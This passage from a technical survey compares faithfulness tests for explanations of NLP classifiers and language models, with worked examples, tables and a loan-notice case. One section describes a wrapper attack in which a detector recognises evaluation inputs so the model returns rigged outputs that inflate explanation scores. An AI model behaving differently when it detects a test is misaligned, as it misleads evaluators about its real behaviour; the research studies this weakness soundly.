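The first model should be right almost every time and the second half the time, because only the inserted tokens indicate the label. The models trained with a shortcut reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, and those trained without it got 50 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the shortcut had not replaced what the models would otherwise have learned. An explanation method passes if it ranks the inserted tokens highest.

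Bastings and colleagues used this to check explanation methods, not any of the four tests. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. The same models could be used to check a test by comparing its score for the inserted tokens with its score for other words.

Checking comprehensiveness or tokens-to-flip this way would need some care. The rule sets the label without regard to the review, so in about half the texts the review itself supports the same label. After the inserted token is removed from such a text, the remaining words still support the model's prediction, so the correct rationale would get a comprehensiveness near 0 and fail to flip the decision. Bastings and colleagues also made a set in which the shortcut always contradicts the text's original label. Using that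 set made little difference to their results, but a check of either measure would require it.

Planted shortcuts also cover only the kinds of reasoning that someone can plant. A test that works when the shortcut is two invented tokens may work less well when a model uses evidence from a whole paragraph.

### Editing what a model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, adapted diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary sentences. A random explanation of this kind would be gibberish, so they edited language models instead. One copy of a model learns that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The sentence "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good test should score it higher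 for the first.

They applied this to seven tests of written explanations, none of which are among the four discussed here. It doesn't extend to those four in any obvious way, because two models that answer "no" for different reasons may well rely on the same words of the question. Two of the results are still relevant.

No test had a diagnosticity significantly above .50 in all eight combinations of task and model. The results could depend heavily on the model. On the same fact-checking task, the test that replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures the change in the answer's score had a diagnosticity of .824 with one model and .280 with another.

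The other result is that ties lower a test's diagnosticity. When the dots test recorded only whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity on the first model was .008, compared with .824 when it used graded scores. The other three tests that Zaman and Srivastava ran in both forms also did better with graded scores on every task. The one-token flip has the same weakness in a quite different setting.

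Edited models are also an imperfect standard. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more likely than the other one under each edited model. It nearly always was on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about capital cities, where the edit had to override widely known facts. A test's score on that task may depend more on the edit than on the quality of the test.

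### Explanations of a model that has been fooled

Another known difference arises when someone tricks a classifier. An adversarial example is a slightly altered text, with a synonym or a misspelling for instance, that gets a different prediction. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, argue that the model's reasoning must then have changed, so a faithful method should explain the two texts differently. They measure the distance between the two rankings of tokens as

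$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's correlation that can handle texts with different tokens. Identical rankings give 0 and reversed ones give 1. The average distance is the method's adversarial sensitivity, and higher is better.

Manna and Sett compared the results with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and leave-one-out, but not with tokens-to-flip. The table shows results for BERT on SST-2, with adversarial examples made by swapping words.

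| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Leave-one-out | Adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .68 | .01 | .33 | .74 |
| SHAP | .61 | .02 | .26 | .71 |
| Integrated gradients × input | .54 | .06 | .02 | .76 |
| Gradient | .36 | .09 | .10 | .17 |
| Gradient × input | .22 | .27 | .01 | .66 |
| Integrated gradients | .19 | .29 | .00 | .53 |

LIME and SHAP do well throughout. Plain gradients rank fourth on comprehensiveness but last on adversarial sensitivity. Gradients multiplied by the input do much better on adversarial sensitivity than on the older measures. Manna and Sett take this disagreement as a reason to adopt adversarial sensitivity, which they present as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

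The measure is a poor way to evaluate the other tests, though. Two unrelated rankings have an average distance of .5, so random scores would easily beat plain gradients and come close to integrated gradients. The distance also depends on whether a method's scores have a sign. In the invented review, the leave-one-out drops for "positive" are .02, .04, .08 and −.07, and the drops for "negative" are the same numbers with the signs reversed. If a small change to the text flipped the prediction without changing each word's influence, signed scores for the predicted class would reverse the ranking and give a distance of 1, while scores that measure only the size of the influence would give a distance of 0. Much of the gap between methods could come from whether their scores are signed.

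### Raising a score by changing the model

A test that someone can pass without improving the explanation is a bad target, even if it usually distinguishes real explanations from random ones. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. Hsia and colleagues showed how this could happen with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both tests run the model on texts with pieces missing, and such texts are easy to recognise.

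They trained a detector that distinguishes full texts, rationales on their own, and texts without their rationale, and that also identifies the class the model had predicted. They then wrapped the classifier in a simple rule:

1. If the input is a full text, return the classifier's normal output.
2. If it is a rationale on its own, return a probability of 1 for the original class.
3. If it is a text without its rationale, return a probability of 0 for the original class.

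Suppose a useless method gives "slow" as its rationale for the positive verdict on the four-token review. Normally that rationale has a comprehensiveness of −.07 and a sufficiency of .75. With a perfect detector, the wrapped model would give "slow" alone a probability of 1 and "brilliant wonderful cast" a probability of 0. Comprehensiveness would rise to .90 and sufficiency would fall to −.10, the best scores any rationale for this review could get.

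The detectors were between 78 and 99.8 per cent accurate, which was enough. On film reviews, comprehensiveness for attention rose from .18 to .89, while the classifier's F1 score on full reviews stayed at 92.4. On MultiRC, the comprehensiveness of random rationales rose from .10 to .75, more than twice the .31 that LIME got from the unaltered model. (The paper prints identical figures for random rationales on film reviews and BoolQ, which looks like a copying error, so MultiRC is the safer example.)

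Sufficiency improved much less. On film reviews the model was already 85.8 per cent confident on the rationales alone, which left little room, but it was still 77.7 per cent confident without them. The two gains also have a joint limit. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the probability on the full text:

$$\big(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\big) - \big(m(x)_j - m(r)_j\big) = m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

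The difference cannot exceed 1. For "brilliant wonderful", it is .95 − .30 = .65. With LIME on BoolQ, the wrapper raised the difference from .16 to the maximum of 1.

The attack requires control over the model, so it does not undermine a comparison of explanation methods on one ordinary classifier that nobody has trained to detect the test. It matters when comparing models, or when accepting a developer's own scores for a system that outsiders cannot inspect. Hsia and colleagues did not try the attack on tokens-to-flip or leave-one-out. Tokens-to-flip seems just as vulnerable, because a wrapper could change the predicted class as soon as the top tokens are removed. Leave-one-out would probably be harder to cheat, since a long text with one word missing looks much like any other text.

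### Searching for the rationale with the best score

Zhou and Shah optimised the explanation without changing the model. They reasoned that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one can search for the ranking that scores best. Hase and colleagues had already searched in this way for rationales of fixed lengths, but Zhou and Shah searched for a complete ranking. They used beam search to maximise average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency. Edin and colleagues later used beam search in much the same way to find the limits of AOPC.

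Two of the tests need no search. Word omission is guaranteed to score best on leave-one-out, and according to Zhou and Shah it is also optimal for the one-token flip, because its top token causes the largest fall in the original class's probability. This reasoning holds with two classes but can fail with three. Suppose removing one token lowers the original class from .50 to .40 and puts the other two at .30 each, while removing a second token instead lowers it only to .45 but raises a rival class to .55. Word omission ranks the first token highest, but only removing the second flips the prediction.

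In their experiment, the model being explained was a RoBERTa classifier of SST sentences. Lower scores are better for sufficiency and tokens-to-flip, and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Tokens-to-flip (fraction) | Flips after one token | Leave-one-out (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | .740 | .020 | .252 | 25.0% | .438 |
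| LIME | .682 | .033 | .281 | 25.5% | .527 |
| SHAP | .612 | .034 | .361 | 23.0% | .369 |
| Word omission | .509 | .040 | .406 | 26.4% | 1.000 |
| Random | .218 | .212 | .723 | 3.4% | .004 |

The search scored best on both metrics it optimised and also on tokens-to-flip, which it did not optimise. Even the narrowest search beat LIME, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence compared with LIME's 4.75.

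Zhou and Shah looked for signs that the search had exploited quirks of the model. If a ranking scored well only because of a few unusual inputs, small random changes to its order should sharply lower its score. The scores of the searched rankings fell slightly faster than those of other methods, but they remained the best even after many tokens had changed places. This is evidence against the crudest kind of exploitation, at least for this one classifier and sentences of about 19 words.

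Their reply to the Goodhart objection is more general. Any test defines an explanation, which is the one that scores best on it. Any explanation method also defines a test, which is how close an explanation comes to that method's output. If someone defines a good explanation by its comprehensiveness, the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness is a legitimate explanation. Unlike the wrapper, it gives true information about how an unaltered model responds when words are removed.

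The strength of this reply depends on whether people want the property the test measures or use it only as a sign of something else. In the running example, the search would choose "wonderful", "brilliant", "cast", "slow", which is a sensible account of the verdict. The ranking that maximises leave-one-out agreement puts "cast" first and is just as legitimate by that test's definition, but the search's ranking would better help a reader understand why the review counted as positive. The odd fragments of text that Hase and colleagues' random search found also satisfy the definition of sufficiency, but few readers would accept them as reasons.

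Zhou and Shah provide evidence on this using their own shortcuts. They gave the training texts random labels and inserted a word or sentence that matched the label. The table shows what share of the inserted words each method ranked at the top.

| Inserted text | Beam search | LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | .91 | .06 |
| A sentence, both classes | .67 | .72 | .70 | .25 |
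| A sentence, one class only | .92 | .84 | .77 | .24 |

When only one class has an inserted sentence, removing it leaves a typical text of the other class, so the probability falls sharply and the search finds the right words. When both classes have one, a text without its sentence resembles neither class, and the ranking with the best scores finds fewer of the inserted words than plain gradients do. Yet gradients had a comprehensiveness of only .327 on the ordinary SST classifier, the lowest of any real method. Counting inserted words is an imperfect standard, because the model may not have needed every word of a sentence like "Not worth the money!", but it is independent of the scores.

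Zhou and Shah draw attention to whether a test is independent of the method it evaluates. Predictions are compared with labels the model never saw, but an explanation method can compute comprehensiveness for itself and optimise it. Planting a shortcut gives the evaluator a known answer that is hidden from the method. Without one, the evaluator can at least use a test or a removal operator that the method did not use to choose its rationale.

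## Choosing a test when the tests disagree

Chan and colleagues open their comparison of faithfulness tests with the film review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They used four methods to explain a convolutional network's prediction for it, and ranked the explanations, with 1 as the best, by sufficiency and by the fraction of tokens that had to be removed to flip the prediction.

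| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by tokens-to-flip |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |

An evaluator who had run only one of the tests would have ranked LIME either best or worst of the four. Chan and colleagues report only ranks, so the gaps may be small. The tests can also disagree without either being wrong, because they run the model on different texts. The sentence has only nine words, so if Chan and colleagues round the percentages up, three of the five fragments in the sufficiency test contain only the top-ranked word. Tokens-to-flip never runs the model on that word alone. Its result depends on how early the ranking lists all the words that could support the verdict.

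The invented review "brilliant wonderful cast slow" (A, B, C and D) shows the same kind of reversal:

| Ranking | Average sufficiency (lower is better) | Tokens to flip (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | .03 | 2 |
| A, C, B, D | −.01 | 3 |

The ranking A, B, D, C starts with both words of praise, so two removals flip the prediction. But it puts "slow" third, which adds evidence against the verdict to the text that the sufficiency test keeps. The ranking A, C, B, D puts "slow" last, so the kept text stays favourable throughout and preserves the decision better. The flip comes later, though, because "cast" is ranked between the two words of praise.

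### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen between any two of three tests: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity to check whether importance scores predict how the output changes when the input does. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score for the original class, $\mathbf{a}$ for the importance scores and $I$ for a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. Then

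$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(\mathbf{a} \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\right].$$

The product $\mathbf{a} \cdot I$ is the fall in score that the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

Which explanation scores best on infidelity depends on how the evaluator changes the input. If each change removes one feature that is either present or absent, infidelity compares each importance score with the leave-one-out drop for that feature. Yeh and colleagues show that the leave-one-out drops are then the best explanation. If the changes are very small and affect one feature at a time, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If the changes remove groups of features, weighted in a particular way by group size, the best explanation is the set of Shapley values.

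For the invented review, the leave-one-out drops are the ideal scores under single removals, and they rank "cast" first. The Shapley values are .268, .283, .085 and −.137, which rank "wonderful" first. An evaluator who has chosen infidelity as the measure therefore still has to choose between explanations that disagree about the most important word.

Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses a model with four features and single removals. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present. The proof needs only these values:

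| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. We compare three explanations, taking the two features with the highest importance scores in each as its rationale. For the rationale {2, 3}, the model scores 7 with only those features, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. It scores 5 with only features 1 and 4, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. For {3, 4}, sufficiency is 20 − 6 = 14 and comprehensiveness is 20 − 1 = 19.

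| Importance scores | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best in one column. Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking. If the model also predicts the other class when the probability falls below .50, the explanation that does best on infidelity also does best on tokens-to-flip, because removing feature 1 flips the prediction on its own, while the other two rankings each need two removals. The explanations' Kendall correlations with the leave-one-out drops are 1, .33 and −.33, which is the same order as infidelity gives.

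Neither odd model behaviour nor the removal operator can explain these reversals. The model is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers its score. The features are switches, so every combination is a legitimate input with a known score.

The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. The sufficiency scores of 13 and 14 are also close, and both are bad. Features 2 and 3 alone keep barely a third of the full score, so an evaluator who wanted a rationale that preserves the decision would reject all three.

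### What a rationale claims

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a rationale alone doesn't determine how it should be read. If a method highlights "brilliant", a reader may take this to mean that the positive verdict depended on the word, or that the word was enough for the verdict. The example classifier has a comprehensiveness of .02 and a sufficiency of .05, so the first reading is false and the second is true. Importance scores can be read in even more ways. They may be taken to predict the size of each change in the output, to rank the tokens, or merely to pick out a few of them.

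Shanklin and colleagues describe eight tests by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They sort the tests into three groups. In the first, which includes infidelity, scores should match observed changes. In the second, which includes comprehensiveness, disturbing the selected features should move the output. In the third, which includes sufficiency, the selected features should support the output by themselves, or changes to the other features should leave it alone. Leave-one-out fits in the first group because it correlates scores with observed drops. Tokens-to-flip is not among the eight but has most in common with comprehensiveness.

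On this view, researchers broadly agree that faithfulness means accuracy about the model's behaviour. They differ on how to interpret an explanation of that behaviour, and we can settle this only by looking at how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg had similarly tied faithfulness to the causal story people read into an explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that their three-part description reproduces each test's ranking exactly. They infer that the tests define different quantities, rather than measuring one quantity more or less well. This inference is weaker than the proof, because even a formula devised as a rough measure of something else defines some quantity exactly. Their other argument, that a highlighted word can carry several claims, is more convincing and does not depend on the proof.

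### Reasons for refusing credit

The paper's main case is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice has had to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation of the regulation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. It doesn't prescribe a method for finding the reasons, and lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

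Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with a reference profile the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as credit history. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues first examine the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where the application fell short. A profile close to the approval threshold suits both purposes, and one of the regulator's example methods uses applicants at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but the researchers' illustration uses a much more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each measure.

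Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency, meaning late payments, adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If that figure were a mistake in the applicant's file, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

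We can apply the other tests to the same numbers by treating "removal" as replacing a factor with its approved value:

| Factors on the notice | Average Shapley share | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum of leave-one-out drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 2.50 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 2.00 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

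The Shapley method and sufficiency both select delinquency and inquiries, which account for the most risk on their own. Comprehensiveness selects either utilisation and delinquency or credit history and delinquency, because correcting either pair removes the most risk. Leave-one-out selects credit history and utilisation, which reduce risk the most when corrected singly, although correcting both achieves no more than correcting one. If the applicant had missed the threshold by 6, correcting utilisation and delinquency would reverse the refusal, but correcting delinquency and inquiries would not.

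An applicant who wants to find errors or qualify next time has good reason to care about the effect of corrections. Shanklin and colleagues don't make that effect the rule, however, because when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, just as with "brilliant" and "wonderful". They leave open how to treat interactions. The law and the purpose of the notice narrow the choice of reference profile considerably, but they don't determine which test to use.

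### Disagreement as measurement error

Other researchers treat conflicting rankings as a fault in the measurement. Much of their evidence comes from image classifiers, where the evaluator blanks out or repaints parts of a picture. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed region can reveal information about the class. Their correction, ROAD, made different tests agree more often.

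*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares two tests. One removes the most influential parts of an image first, which resembles averaged comprehensiveness, and the other removes the least influential parts first, which resembles averaged sufficiency. In an example with three explanation methods, integrated gradients ranked first in the most-influential-first test and last in the other when the gaps were filled with material from other training images. When an image generator filled the gaps, those positions were reversed.

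This is hard to explain by saying that the tests check different claims. If integrated gradients had found the regions the decision depended on, but not regions that could support it alone, changing the filler should not have reversed the result. Blücher and colleagues propose scoring methods by the gap between the two curves. A filler that quickly destroys the model's confidence lowers both curves, so taking the difference removes much of that effect. The combined score ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of removing image regions.

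The combined score is consistent, but it can pick the wrong features for a reader's purpose. In the four-feature model, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is −5 for {1, 2}, 2 for {2, 3} and 5 for {3, 4}, so the combined score picks {3, 4}. A reader who wants the features that best support the decision on their own needs {2, 3}. Subtracting the scores gives a point of each the same weight, and the measurements don't justify that weighting.

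Correcting the removal operator doesn't always make rankings agree either. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used ROAD to rank eight methods on two combinations of dataset and model, each with both removal orders, and the rankings still did not correlate consistently. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the methods, since a method can suit one model and not another.

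Cases with a known answer give better evidence of error. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) used a logistic regression, for which they could calculate the true explanation of every prediction. They assigned a growing share of these explanations to the wrong inputs. A sound test should give steadily worse scores as that share grows. Of the three tests, only an ablation test did so. It disturbs the features in order of importance and records how the model's performance declines. PGI, which measures the change in output when noise disturbs the top $k$ features, was one of the two that failed.

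PGI also gave unstable results on a dataset of spam e-mails. Barr and colleagues compared several reference inputs, using integrated gradients as the explanation method. One scored best for $k$ up to 11, another for $k$ from 12 to 41, and a third for larger $k$. At one setting, random scores beat a real explanation. PGI is one of the eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct, so a test can fit their scheme exactly and still measure badly. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the right test may depend on the context.

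Tests can also differ in how strict they are. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to explanations that language models wrote for commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests disagreed on 48 per cent of the questions. In about two thirds of those cases, the same test passed the explanation, so it was probably more lenient. Leniency can't be the whole reason, because the other test passed the explanation in the remaining cases.

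Tests can disagree because of measurement error, because they test different claims, or both, and an evaluator can partly separate these causes. If one test ranks the explanations differently when only the removal operator, the noise or the random seed changes, its measurement is unreliable. If each test gives a stable ranking but the rankings differ, the tests probably address different claims. In the four-feature model, the tests disagree even though measurement error is zero.

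### One standard test

Chan and colleagues favour standardising on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the best balance of diagnosticity and computation required. A common standard makes results comparable between papers and stops researchers from reporting whichever test makes their method look best.

However, the two recommended tests rank {2, 3} and {3, 4} in opposite orders, so they don't give a single answer. Diagnosticity can't settle which test to use, because it doesn't show which claim a reader needs. A very diagnostic test of sufficiency is still the wrong test for an applicant who wants to know what to correct. Diagnosticity is more useful for ruling tests out, because a test that can't distinguish real explanations from random ones is a poor choice for any question.

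### Matching the test to the question

The table gives a default test for each of four common questions. The model run counts are for one rationale or ranking of a text with $n$ tokens, and include the run on the full text.

| Question | Test | Model runs | Main failure | Pair with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was anything decisive left out? | Comprehensiveness | 2, or 6 with ERASER's five lengths | Passes a rationale that contains only part of a combination | Sufficiency |
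| Could the decision be reproduced from this text alone? | Sufficiency | 2, or 6 with ERASER's five lengths | A short fragment may get its score by accident | Comprehensiveness |
| How much must change before the outcome changes? | Tokens-to-flip | Up to $n + 1$ | Some predictions never flip, often because they match the default class | Comprehensiveness at each step |
| What does each token add, given all the others? | Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | Redundant tokens look unimportant | Comprehensiveness of the low-scoring tokens together |

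**Was anything decisive left out?** Low comprehensiveness is fairly direct evidence that something was, because the model could still support its decision from the words outside the rationale. High comprehensiveness is less conclusive. For "not bad", the rationale "not" scores well on comprehensiveness even though it omits "bad", and only its poor sufficiency shows that a word is missing.

**Could the decision be reproduced from this text alone?** A good sufficiency score means that it could, at least for this model and removal operator. The score doesn't show that the model needed the text, and low comprehensiveness is a reason to doubt that it did, as with "brilliant". Comprehensiveness could also be low if the model assigned the fragment the same class by accident, so a short rationale also needs to be tested with a second removal operator.

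**How much must change before the outcome changes?** Tokens-to-flip gives the count for one ranking of the tokens, which is not necessarily the smallest possible count. If the evaluator records the probability at every step, the same runs also give comprehensiveness. The recorded probabilities show whether a prediction that never flipped was weakening or stayed firm. For decisions about people, the evaluator should replace values rather than delete them, because an applicant can reduce a debt but can't submit an application without a credit history field.

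Leave-one-out measures what each token adds given all the others, so it is the right test when someone is considering a single edit. It can miss duplicates such as "brilliant" and "wonderful", because each may score low while the other remains. To find them, the evaluator can remove several low-scoring tokens at once. A long text has too many groups to try them all, so the evaluator has to start with likely substitutes, such as synonyms or repeated statements.

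To use the table, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the sentence that a reader will take from the explanation, such as "without these two factors, we would have approved the loan".
2. Choose the matching test before calculating any scores. A developer who has already seen four results can pick the question that gives the best one.
3. Fix the rationale length and the replacement for removed material. For the loan, that means a profile near the approval threshold.
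4. Run the test under two removal operators, with random rationales for comparison. If the ranking of explanations changes, repair the measurement before interpreting the result.
5. Run the paired test. If it disagrees, report both results with the question that each one answers. An average would answer neither.

A single use may need more than one test. A developer who suspects that one irrelevant word caused an error can start with the leave-one-out drop for that word, which takes two runs of the model. If the drop is small, the developer can then remove the word together with its likely substitutes. A clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on the highlighted symptoms needs sufficiency to check whether those symptoms alone support the diagnosis, and comprehensiveness to check whether the model would have made the same diagnosis without them. If it would have, the clinician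 should look at the rest of the record before relying on the explanation.

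## Applying the tests to explanations written by language models

A user can ask a language model to classify the review "brilliant wonderful cast slow" and give its reason in the same prompt. The model may list "brilliant" and "wonderful", or it may write that the reviewer was enthusiastic about the film. Both are self-explanations. The listed words form a rationale, so the four tests apply to them once the evaluator has decided how to measure a change in the output. The sentence about enthusiasm needs different tests because it contains no words from the review that the evaluator could delete from the input.

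### What changes when the output is text

A classifier returns a probability for each class, but many commercial language models return only text. They may also refuse to answer, which a classifier can't do. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, found that models sometimes refused to classify sentences with words missing, so the researchers' prompt said that the text need not make sense and asked for a best guess. An evaluator who counts refusals as changed answers will give a good comprehensiveness score to any rationale whose removal makes the text unreadable. Leaving refusals out hides how often they happen, so a report should state their number separately.

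A model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and small changes in spacing, capitalisation or punctuation can change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests rarely measure this sensitivity separately. If a model changes its answer in 10 per cent of repeated runs on the full text, a change in 12 per cent of runs without the rationale is weak evidence that the model relied on it.

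Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT classified 92 per cent of film-review sentences correctly when it gave only a prediction, 88 per cent when it had to explain its prediction afterwards and 85 per cent when it had to explain first. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each prompt as a separate model. The prompt must stay the same for the full and altered texts, or the test will also measure the effect of the prompt.

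### Three ways to score highlighted words

An evaluator who can't get the model's probabilities can record whether the answer changes. If the probabilities are available, the evaluator can measure how much the log-probability falls, which also works for long responses. The table shows both measures for the running example, alongside the ordinary scores.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Answer changes without it? | Answer survives on it alone? | Log-probability: drop without it / gain on it alone |
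|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant wonderful" | .60 / −.05 | yes | yes | 1.10 / .05 |
| "brilliant" | .02 / .05 | no | yes | .02 / −.06 |
| "cast" | .08 / .45 | no | no | .09 / −.69 |
| "slow" | −.07 / .75 | no | no | −.07 / −1.79 |

Averaging the yes-or-no results over many texts gives rates for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and higher is better for both. Yes-or-no results lose detail, though. "Cast" and "slow" get the same result, although only "slow" is evidence against the verdict. Tokens-to-flip needs no change. Leave-one-out loses the most detail, because no single removal changes the answer and all four words tie.

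For a response $R$ of many tokens, the log-probability is the sum over its tokens, each predicted from the input $x$ and the response so far:

$$\log p(R \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(R_t \mid x, R_{<t}).$$

The evaluator keeps the original response fixed, as with the original class in classification, and calculates the response's probability after the removal. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and leave-one-out then work as before. Tokens-to-flip also needs a rule for when two differently worded responses count as the same answer, because almost any removal will change some word of a long response.

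### ChatGPT's explanations in 2023

Huang and colleagues ran all four tests and the one-token flip on ChatGPT's explanations of 100 sentences from SST. The prompt asked ChatGPT to score every word between −1 and 1. They had no access to token probabilities, so they used the confidence ChatGPT wrote in its answer. The table compares the self-explanations with LIME and word omission, separately for each of the two prompts.

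| Prompt and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Flips after one token | Tokens-to-flip (fraction) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain first: word omission | .15 | .26 | 18% | .57 | .00 |
| Explain first: LIME | .17 | .22 | 13% | .50 | −.02 |
| Explain first: self-explanation | .19 | .25 | 16% | .55 | −.03 |
| Predict first: word omission | .20 | .23 | 14% | .64 | −.02 |
| Predict first: LIME | .27 | .20 | 10% | .56 | .02 |
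| Predict first: self-explanation | .27 | .22 | 7% | .56 | −.01 |

Self-explanations did about as well as LIME and required far less computation. LIME needed an average of 183 altered texts per sentence and took about 20 minutes, while the model produced its self-explanation along with the prediction.

The leave-one-out scores in the last column cast doubt on the comparison. Word omission should score 1 by definition, but it scored about 0. ChatGPT tended to write round numbers such as .80 and .90, and its confidence often stayed the same when a word was missing. With the explain-first prompt, removing a word had no effect for 82.6 per cent of words, so random tie-breaking determined most of the ranking. The importance scores also had an average of only 2.7 different values in a sentence of 18 words.

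Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have been unable to separate good explanations from bad ones. They also report no random baseline, so "on par with LIME" might mean that both were good or that both were close to chance. ChatGPT's written confidence also needs care, because the prompt asked for confidence in whichever class it chose, but the formula for a flip treats the number as the probability of "positive". If the class changes after a removal, an evaluator has to subtract the new confidence from 1 before comparing it with the old one.

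*Mind the Gap* later tested more models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on three classification tasks. It studied extractive self-explanations, which quote words from the input, and found that they largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully reflect how the models reached their decisions.

### English explanations for text in other languages

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied whether the language of an explanation affects the evidence a model cites. A bank, for example, might want an English explanation of how its model classified a complaint written in Hindi. The researchers translated test sets for three tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, for a label, passages copied from the input, and a short explanation in either the input's language or English. The copied passages stayed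 in the input's language, so the researchers could mask them in both cases.

Comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the cited passages are masked, and sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when everything else is masked. The next table gives Qwen's results for Hindi. Agreement is the overlap with human rationales, and higher is better for every measure.

| Task and explanation language | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement |
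|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi | .719 | .253 | .417 |
| e-SNLI, English | .461 | .387 | .467 |
| FEVER, Hindi | .579 | .334 | .197 |
| FEVER, English | .101 | .612 | .243 |
| Hate speech, Hindi | .616 | .312 | .354 |
| Hate speech, English | .567 | .361 | .290 |

In all 24 combinations of task, language and model, English explanations lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency. Accuracy changed by no more than .01. Agreement with people rose in 12 of the 16 combinations for e-SNLI and FEVER, but in only 4 of 8 for hate speech, where Banerjee and colleagues think English loses slang and cultural cues. Rewording the prompt made little difference. For Qwen on Hindi e-SNLI, comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of about .03 across five paraphrases of the prompt, compared with a gap of .258 between the explanation languages.

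Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence given with English explanations reads like a good summary but isn't what the model relied on. They call high sufficiency with low comprehensiveness the signature of a justification made up afterwards. But "brilliant" in the running example shows the same pattern, and the model may still use that word.

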